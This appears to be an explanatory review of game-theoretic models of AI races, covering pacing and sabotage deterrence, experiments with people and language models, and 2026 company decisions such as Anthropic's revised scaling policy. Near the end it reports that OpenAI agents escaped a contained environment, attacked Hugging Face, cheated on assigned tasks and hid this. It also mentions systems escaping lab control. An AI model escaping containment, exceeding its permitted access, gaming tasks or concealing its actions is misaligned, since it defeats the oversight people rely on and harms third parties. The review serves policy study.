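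Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would fall from 0.1 to 0.04 and from 0.25 to 0.1, because a firm that kept to the safety threshold would give up less growth. Patience does not affect these boundaries when the hazard is constant, but it favours pacing when the hazard rises as firms go further beyond the threshold.

How early the firms start also matters. With a hazard of 0.2, two evenly matched firms would pause and wait for safety only if they were less than about ten months of full-speed development beyond the threshold. Waiting from that point would take about 19 months, during which their profits wouldn't grow and the hazard would continue. Firms that had gone further would prefer to keep racing, although both would have chosen to pace if they had started at the threshold.

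### Hidden progress

A company can have a better system in its laboratory than any it has released. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that firms see each other's progress only after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm that breaks an understanding to hold back can race while its rival is still holding back. By the time the rival responds, the firm that broke the understanding has a lead that it can keep.

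The table uses the same numbers as before. The last column shows how long the lag can be before secret racing becomes more profitable than pacing.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing | None |
| 0.12 | 5 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing | 22 months |
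| 0.20 | 5 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing | Any |

If the hazard is 0.12 and firms can hide their progress for a year, both still prefer joint pacing, but each does better by secretly racing, which turns their stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. A firm may therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased work, because its rival will hold back only if it expects to detect cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the company, such as one from the research organisation METR, could provide this visibility.

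This version of the model assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its maker releases it. The assumption is convenient but implausible, because a system could escape control inside the laboratory. If one did, a lag would leave rivals unaware of a danger they already faced.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, treats delays differently. It assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, rational firms never go past the point where either would stop if its rival stood still, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

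Competing firms still continue longer than a firm without a serious rival would. In one example, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while two competitors might continue until about 3.5, when the hazard is nearly twice as high.

Now suppose each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and the danger keeps growing. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. With a shorter delay, the firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, so both may wait too long.

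Mistrust has a similar effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop racing. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is roughly proportional to the square of the probability that a rival is crazy, so halving that probability cuts the chance by about three quarters.

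Faster monitoring doesn't always help in this case. A firm that would have stopped on trust may wait for proof if proof comes quickly enough that it loses little by waiting. So at intermediate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and a larger improvement can restore it. Slightly better inspections might therefore make rivals more hesitant to stop first, unless they agree to stop on the same day.

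### What these models leave out

In both models, a firm with a lead earns more than its rival, but it can't win outright by putting the rival out of business or disarming a country. The models therefore don't resolve the objection that a player who cheats and wins outright escapes punishment. They apply to restraint between companies that expect to keep competing, or between states whose advantage grows gradually.

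Both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast the hazard rises beyond it. Real developers disagree about both, so one could think it was keeping to the threshold while its rival thought it had crossed it and broken their understanding. Under a grim trigger, this honest disagreement would start a permanent race. A more forgiving strategy would avoid this but give a deliberate cheat more time.

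*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. But pacing would slow that research too if researchers need the newest systems to study, and would speed it up if companies moved staff and computing power from development to safety. The paper's models also include only two firms, so they leave out the possibility that a third overtakes them while they hold back.

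Finally, an understanding that suits both firms may not suit anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh show that at some intermediate levels of hazard, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the safe level than by pacing. In the example above, this is possible at a hazard of 0.15.

### Sabotage in place of enforcement

If a cheat could win before its rivals punished it, the rivals would have to act before it won. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds on this idea to propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state can expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, so it has less reason to try.

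According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states might start with cyberattacks on a rival, then corrupt its models, and in extreme cases destroy its data centres or chip supply. If the threat of these attacks works, they never have to carry them out, because each state polices its own developers to avoid provoking the others.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are vulnerable because frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most laboratories have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Developers could protect themselves, but doing so would slow them down.

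They suggest one main red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors with very little human oversight. This could give one state an overwhelming lead or produce a system that nobody controls. Rivals who fear either outcome have reason to stop it.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it needs weapons that would survive one and a way to know who attacked. Under MAIM, a saboteur strikes first and can stay anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a developer expecting sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who was responsible.

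But the projects have to remain vulnerable. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because these could undermine nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, states are similarly supposed to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's call for much stronger security at American laboratories, because some measures that keep out spies would also keep out saboteurs.

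*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes two claims. The descriptive claim is that the threat of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that people should try to get the United States and China to advance slowly together under this threat. The descriptive claim requires, among other things, that China would resort to sabotage to avoid losing its power and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. If there is an 80 per cent chance that China would resort to sabotage, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then back down, the threat has at most a 64 per cent chance of working.

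### Is sabotage the punishment or the crime?

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), reaches a bleaker result. It models the United States and China as two players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and each addition makes the rivalry worse.

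In Root's single-round game, sabotage is how a player defects, whereas under MAIM it is how a player punishes defection. This matters because a threat of sabotage deters only if the other side expects to be safe from it if it holds back. If China would sabotage American data centres whatever the United States did, the United States would gain no safety by holding back and would do better to protect its data centres and hurry.

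A state that wanted to use sabotage as a deterrent would therefore have to leave its rival's ordinary projects alone, even when damaging them would bring an advantage. Its cyber units might find this hard. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence services and cyber commands readily spy on rivals and prepare attacks, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. They use this as evidence that states would be ready to carry out the threat, but it is also a reason to doubt that states would save sabotage for serious violations.

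Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, so Root's finding about repetition is consistent with the formula at the start of the section. Repetition can make a rivalry worse if gains carry over between rounds, because damaging a rival in one round leaves it weaker in the next. The standard repeated game excludes this effect by starting every round with the same payoffs.

In a last extension, Root adds accumulating risks that both countries share, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on keeping the technology from spreading. Root starts from a much more hostile game than Roussel and colleagues or Fudenberg and Koh, but all three results show that a greater shared danger can give rivals a reason to restrain themselves.

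### Would a state carry out the threat?

A threat of sabotage also fails if the target thinks it is a bluff. Suppose that for a state considering sabotage, a continued stalemate is worth 2 and a war is worth −10. If no war follows, its attack has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the rival. If living under a victorious rival would be worth 0, the attack is worthwhile only when the chance of war is below about 14 per cent. If it would be worth −8, that threshold rises to 80 per cent.

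So the threat is most credible from states that see a rival's superintelligence as almost as bad as war, and those states would also accept the greatest risk of war to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Hendrycks and Khoja want clear steps of escalation and constant communication so that states have options short of war.

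This is a fair reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world, but MAIM should be compared with a race in which states haven't announced that they will attack one another's data centres. An announcement could reduce misunderstandings, as MAIM's proponents hope, or commit a government to an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Neither side has evidence from an actual case of AI sabotage between great powers, and the nuclear comparison is of limited use because MAIM calls for attacks on property before anyone has fought.

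Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, and separately David Abecassis, raise another objection. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or the sabotage succeeds, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. The threat of sabotage therefore deters a state only if continuing puts more than the project at risk. Hendrycks and Khoja try to answer this objection.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending a project against sabotage would use up resources, and that a state which ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. They doubt that any state would then press on. The drain on resources is a good reason to expect sabotage to slow a determined state, and the delay might be valuable if others used it well. Whether the state would stop depends on the stronger measures, and therefore again on the risk of war.

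### How would anyone know when to strike?

States would also need to know how far their rivals' AI had advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. Spies may find a large data centre without learning what its computers are doing, and some important advances might come from better methods rather than more hardware.

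If rivals rarely crossed the red line, many alarms would be false even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the line in a given year, and intelligence services detect 90 per cent of crossings but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false. A state that struck at every alarm would usually attack a rival that had not crossed the line, and the rival would learn that restraint gave it no protection.

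A state could wait for better evidence, but it might run out of time. Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if the time proved shorter. Earlier red lines would leave more time to respond, but they would also cover more ordinary research, so states would argue more over what counted as a violation.

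They argue that the red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the American power grid. This shows that a vague threat can coexist with restraint, although rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Everyone would also notice a power failure, whereas a company could automate its research gradually and in private.

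In Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the dispute is with an earlier step of the argument.

He restates the first premise of MAIM as the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. He and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one.

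If Wildeford and Delaney are right, states have less reason to sabotage each other and less need to. A state that cheats but can't win outright still has to face its rivals in later rounds, so ordinary punishment can deter it. The case for sabotage is strongest if victory would end the game, which is also when mistakes and delays in detecting cheating would do the most harm.

Some researchers want to make losing the AI race less dangerous. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons and to make its own AI industry harder to disrupt. Their strategy doesn't aim to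 win the race or slow it down.

Their strategy could still make restraint easier, because a state that has less to fear from losing needs less assurance before it holds back. A state can prepare this way without trusting its rival or detecting what the rival is doing. But preparations against a hostile country's weapons may do little against an AI system that has escaped that country's control.

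## How do people and AI models play these games in experiments?

Game theorists work out what players would do if they understood their payoffs and reasoned well. Experimenters can check whether anyone plays that way, because they set the payoffs themselves. They can also change one feature of a game, such as its name, and keep everything else the same.

### People in an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment that comes closest to an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they paid participants to play online in pairs, with each player acting as a company competing for "technological supremacy". They adapted the rules from a mathematical model in *To regulate or not* (2019).

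In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it would last nine rounds on average. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 units more than a safe one in each round, whatever the rival did.

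The more often a player chose unsafe development, the greater its risk of a setback if it won. In one version of the game, a winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 60 per cent chance of losing all its earnings from the race, and one who had chosen it half the time had a 30 per cent chance. In the other versions, the maximum risk was 10 or 90 per cent. The risk was private, meaning that a setback did not affect the rival.

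Two players who always chose safety could expect 59 units each. Two who never did could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent. Players therefore had a strong joint interest in safety in the two riskier versions. Yet the 338 people in the main analysis chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in both of those versions, compared with 64 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent.

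Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. They also expected each person's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10 per cent version only after seeing some of the results, so its higher rate of unsafe play is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would have been.

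A 90 per cent risk may have deterred people so little because nobody had to take all of it. Against a rival who always chose the safe option, one unsafe choice in a nine-round race was enough to win by half a step. That choice carried a 10 per cent chance of a setback but raised a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. Each player therefore did best by being slightly less careful than the other, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

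After their predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe development right after their rival did. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled after a rival's unsafe choice, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. This looks like retaliation or self-defence, but the pattern could also appear if some pairs contained two reckless people. In a second analysis, which accounted for differences between pairs, the association was much weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

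The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. People who were behind chose unsafe development more often mainly when both players had been safe in the previous round, and even that result was significant only in some versions of the analysis. The rules also gave a losing player a good reason to be reckless, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. A player who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units every round at no risk. In reality, a developer that is behind could cause a disaster without ever taking the lead.

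### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often the models chose unsafe development. The last row gives an evolutionary model's prediction.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
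| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten races, so small differences in the table mean little. People didn't follow the evolutionary prediction either. Domingos and Han could match their participants' behaviour only by adding a lot of random variation to the evolutionary model.

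Pham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 separately. It almost always chose unsafe development at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Across the three risk levels, it chose unsafe development 33 per cent of the time in the first five rounds, which suggests that it also chose safe development at the middle level. If so, it made the best choice for the pair at every level. But it was playing a copy of itself, and a rival that made one unsafe move would have beaten it.

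GPT-5.4 nano had almost the same average as people over the first five rounds (54 per cent against 56), but it played differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it was of very little use in predicting GPT-5.4 nano's. People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play and found all eleven among people, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's races fell into just three.

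When Pham and colleagues changed one sentence in the instructions to describe the head of the company as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play by the AI models rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's willingness to take risks, as measured by the gambles, had almost no connection with how they played.

Only two models played in larger races, and no people did. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5 nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. This is weak evidence against the theory that more competitors mean more danger, because adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and made the instructions longer.

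It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 per cent of the time and an expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. When they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices if P meant safe but not if Q did. Larger models may do much better, but plausible moves don't show that a model understood the game.

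### Language models as advisers

Officials may come to ask language models for advice on decisions like these, and *GT-HarmBench* gives some idea of the advice they might get. In its 1,535 scenarios, the model reads a first-person description of a dangerous situation, such as the defence minister's dilemma over autonomous weapons described earlier, and chooses what to do. Researchers tested 15 models, mostly from 2025, and counted how often two copies of the same model reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff. The pairs did so 61 per cent of the time overall, but the results depended heavily on the model and the game.

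| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved most like a textbook player. It usually defected in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the dominant strategy, and usually cooperated in the stag hunt, where joint cooperation is an equilibrium. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, even though a selfish player has less reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so payoffs alone can't explain their behavior.

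A model that scores high in this test can still give bad advice to a single government. In the autonomous weapons scenario, Claude 4.5 Opus chose to accept limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. If two rival ministers each followed one of these models, the one following Claude would get the sucker's payoff. When different models played each other, their scores fell by an average of six percentage points, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

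How officials phrase a question could matter as much as which model they ask. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of jointly best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they gave models only the numbers, the models chose joint defection, the equilibrium, in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. A ministry that turned its problem into a payoff table before asking for advice might therefore get a more aggressive answer than one that described it in words.

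The researchers also told six of the models that they could use various institutions. A trusted mediator, who privately recommended an action to each side, raised the share of jointly best outcomes across all the games from 62 to 93 per cent. Messages and binding contracts sometimes led to worse outcomes. In chicken, a model that expected its rival to swerve often drove straight on, and collisions rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. The mediator existed only as a few sentences in the instructions, though, so the test doesn't show that real governments would trust one or follow its advice.

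### Role-playing the race

In a role-play, players can negotiate, spy, break promises and invent moves that aren't in any payoff table. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced a role-play game that later became Intelligence Rising. Teams act as the US and Chinese governments and as companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects three facilitators' impressions of 43 games run between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total.

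The facilitators usually saw a race develop between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Companies generally sided with their own country. In most games, players stole one another's models and technical secrets. Several teams often reached the decisive technology at about the same time, which cannot happen in most of the models above because they assume a single winner.

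When one bloc did fall behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. This gives some support to the claim behind MAIM that states would attack to avoid losing, but less to the hope that the prospect of an attack would stop the race, since the blocs raced anyway. However, the players may not have had the clear red lines and warnings that MAIM's proponents want.

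Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments took control of their companies or partnered with them. Players often used deception, even after agreeing to slow down. But the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often depends on a guarantee that each state will keep its autonomy and values. Such a guarantee would make losing less harmful, and in the stag hunts above, this also reduces the assurance a player needs to cooperate.

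Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe recurring patterns without counting how often each occurred, and the three facilitators also co-wrote the paper. The game is meant partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and it starts from conditions that resemble a race, so it is hardly surprising that a race usually follows. Players also have nothing real to lose from a war, which may be more exciting to play than a long negotiation. The exercise is more useful for finding moves that analysts have overlooked than for estimating how likely anyone is to make them.

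### What a name can change

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, asked American students to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They told some students it was called the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game". The payoffs were identical, but roughly two-thirds of the students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game. The name also had a strong effect in a second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors.

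Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), written for a classroom version, explains that players of the Community Game agreed to cooperate sooner and broke their agreements less often. Most players who were given the more competitive name, the Wall Street Game, ended with fewer points, both individually and collectively.

Liberman, Samuels and Ross also asked people to use the players' reputations to predict how they would behave. The predictions failed to distinguish cooperators from defectors, and the predictors greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. Anyone who forecasts a rival's choices from its leader's character may be making the same mistake.

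A name can matter without changing anyone's values. Restraint can be stable in a repeated game, but only if each player expects it from the other, and a word like "community" may be enough to create that expectation. (Whether political talk of an AI race works in the same way is a question for later.)

### Talking before playing

In experiments with the single-round prisoner's dilemma, players cooperate much more when they can make promises, even if nobody can enforce them. Game theorists call such promises "cheap talk". They don't change the payoffs, so in theory they shouldn't help selfish players cooperate.

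Without communication, cooperation often declines. In a public goods game, people contribute to a shared fund, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among them. In a group of four, a person who contributes 1 gets back only 0.5, although all four double their money if everyone contributes. An article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that in many experiments people cooperate at first but start free-riding after several rounds.

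In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), Daniel Balliet combined the results of earlier experiments and found that letting people communicate raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect in psychology. Talking face to face helped more than twice as much as exchanging written messages, and communication helped more in larger groups. The result for larger groups is encouraging for a problem with many players, but even a large laboratory group is small enough for everyone to hear everyone else.

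Talk probably helps people in two ways. They learn what others intend, which gives players in a stag hunt the assurance they need. They also feel bound by what they have said, which can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if the person who made the promise controls what happens next. A chief executive who promises a rival that the company will slow down still has to persuade the board and investors, who made no such promise.

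### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a game that more closely resembles a shared catastrophe in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten people had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a loss that would hit all of them. They could exchange proposals and pledges first, but nobody could enforce a pledge. Most groups avoided the loss when they knew how much they needed, but they almost always failed when the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

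Suppose a group needs only one more contribution of 1 to avert a loss of 15 for each member. Anyone who notices the gap gains by filling it, so the known threshold makes the problem a stag hunt. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any whole number from 101 to 200, another contribution of 1 within that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.15 to the contributor, less than the 1 they contribute, so the problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

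In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often succeeded again once the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. Research that locates the danger more precisely could therefore make cooperation easier, even if it doesn't reduce the danger. But a small improvement in precision might not be enough.

AI developers are much closer to the uncertain version, because they disagree about which capabilities would be dangerous and how far away those capabilities are. A developer can always reason that one more model probably won't cross the line, and it may be right until a model does. A clear limit that all sides accept might help, even if nobody can show that it is in exactly the right place.

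### From paid participants to heads of state

The participants in the AI race experiment were 28 years old on average, and 44 per cent were South African. They played against anonymous strangers for a few pounds. Nobody can infer from their choices that an AI company will neglect safety 56 per cent of the time, because a different prize or rule about setbacks might have produced a very different figure. The effects of a name or a conversation are more likely to carry over, because they appeared among people who faced the same payoffs. These effects could still differ considerably in size when billions of dollars or a country's security is at stake.

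Leaders have advisers and months to think, so they should be less likely to misunderstand the rules than someone playing online for 20 minutes. But leaders don't get a page of rules to study, so they have to guess the payoffs, the number of rounds and the chance of disaster. Their advisers may also have interests of their own. Leaders also know their rivals and expect to deal with them again, which gives them more ways to punish cheating and more old grievances.

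A more serious obstacle to applying the AI race results is that a person who chose unsafe development risked only their own bonus. If a disaster would also harm the rival and millions of bystanders, a player who cares about them has another reason to be careful. A selfish player might instead be less careful, because its own caution would no longer protect it from a reckless rival, as in Tan's model. Domingos and Han's experiment can't show which response would be more common.

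The results for language models have a more direct use, because officials might consult the systems that the researchers tested. But they go out of date quickly. Two of the models in *GT-HarmBench*, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, were no longer available when the researchers wanted to retest them. A government that relied on a model's advice would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the wording of its questions.

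## What have companies and governments done so far?

During 2026, AI companies and governments had to decide whether to hold back. Game-theoretic models make different predictions about who will hold back, for how long and in response to what, and these decisions fit some models better than others. No single event can prove a model right, because nobody knows what payoffs the companies and governments faced, and none of the decisions will recur in exactly the same form.

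Players' actions usually reveal more about their intentions than their statements do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player that intends to race still gains if its rivals slow down, so it has a reason to praise restraint. Suppose, using invented percentages, that you think a rival is equally likely to be a stag hunter, which would hold back if the others did, or a racer, which wouldn't. If 90 per cent of stag hunters and 80 per cent of racers would publicly endorse a joint slowdown, your rival's endorsement should raise your confidence that it is a stag hunter only from 50 to 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of stag hunters but only 10 per cent of racers would stop a large training run, seeing your rival stop one should raise your confidence to 86 per cent. In Grace's example with a 50 per cent chance of doom, a player needed to be 80 per cent sure of its rival to hold back, so only the stopped run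 would give it enough confidence.

A promise to hold back if others do is also easy to make. It becomes informative when the others have held back and whoever made the promise has to keep it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, any such delay depends on what competitors do.

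Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

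In the payoff tables above, a player that holds back alone makes itself worse off, which is the usual complaint about falling behind. Anthropic goes further and says that holding back alone might make the whole world worse off, in which case even a selfless developer shouldn't stop. Whether that is true depends on how rivals respond. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down somewhat when one laboratory does, and the overall risk falls. Anthropic has to assume either that its rivals would keep up their speed or that safety research at the frontier is valuable enough to outweigh the danger of one more company in the race. It could be right, but it has an obvious interest in believing this because it makes its money from frontier AI.

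Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider adds that earlier versions of the policy always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. So the episode is better evidence of what Anthropic expects of its rivals than of how it behaves when one of them overtakes it. It supports the prediction, common to the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, that a developer won't bind itself to a long pause alone.

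In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change besides rivalry. It said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests can't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies remain ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time researchers finish. This resembles Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, in which groups that didn't know where the danger began almost always failed to avoid it. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND describes one security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible", so a company that promised to pause until it met such a standard might never restart.

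In place of the old promise, Anthropic described two situations in which it would still delay. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. (A highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.)

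In a close race, a company that kept these commitments would act like a stag hunter. With a large lead, it would act like the leader in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, which pauses because its lead allows it to. But neither commitment applies in a close race where only some rivals are careful, and each added competitor makes the second condition harder to meet. If three rivals each had an independent 80 per cent chance of qualifying, all three would qualify only about half the time.

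Suppose two leading companies both adopted the second commitment. Each would have to keep its strong protections if both already had them, but if neither did, neither would have to introduce them. Both outcomes are stable, as in any stag hunt, so the commitment could preserve mutual restraint but not start it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included an appendix of commitments about competitors.

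The policy's earlier history is more encouraging. Anthropic hoped it would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. In May 2025, Anthropic also introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, by itself and at what it calls reasonable cost. Developers evidently copy one another's precautions and take some without being sure that others will. But a company sacrifices little by adopting a framework it can rewrite, and the May 2025 safeguards left Anthropic free to keep developing at full speed.

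### Pausing alone

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work without any agreement, a few months after Anthropic explained why it couldn't promise to pause alone. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin describes how the agents organised themselves to escape a contained environment and cheat on their assigned tasks while hiding what they were doing.

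Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that prepared its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

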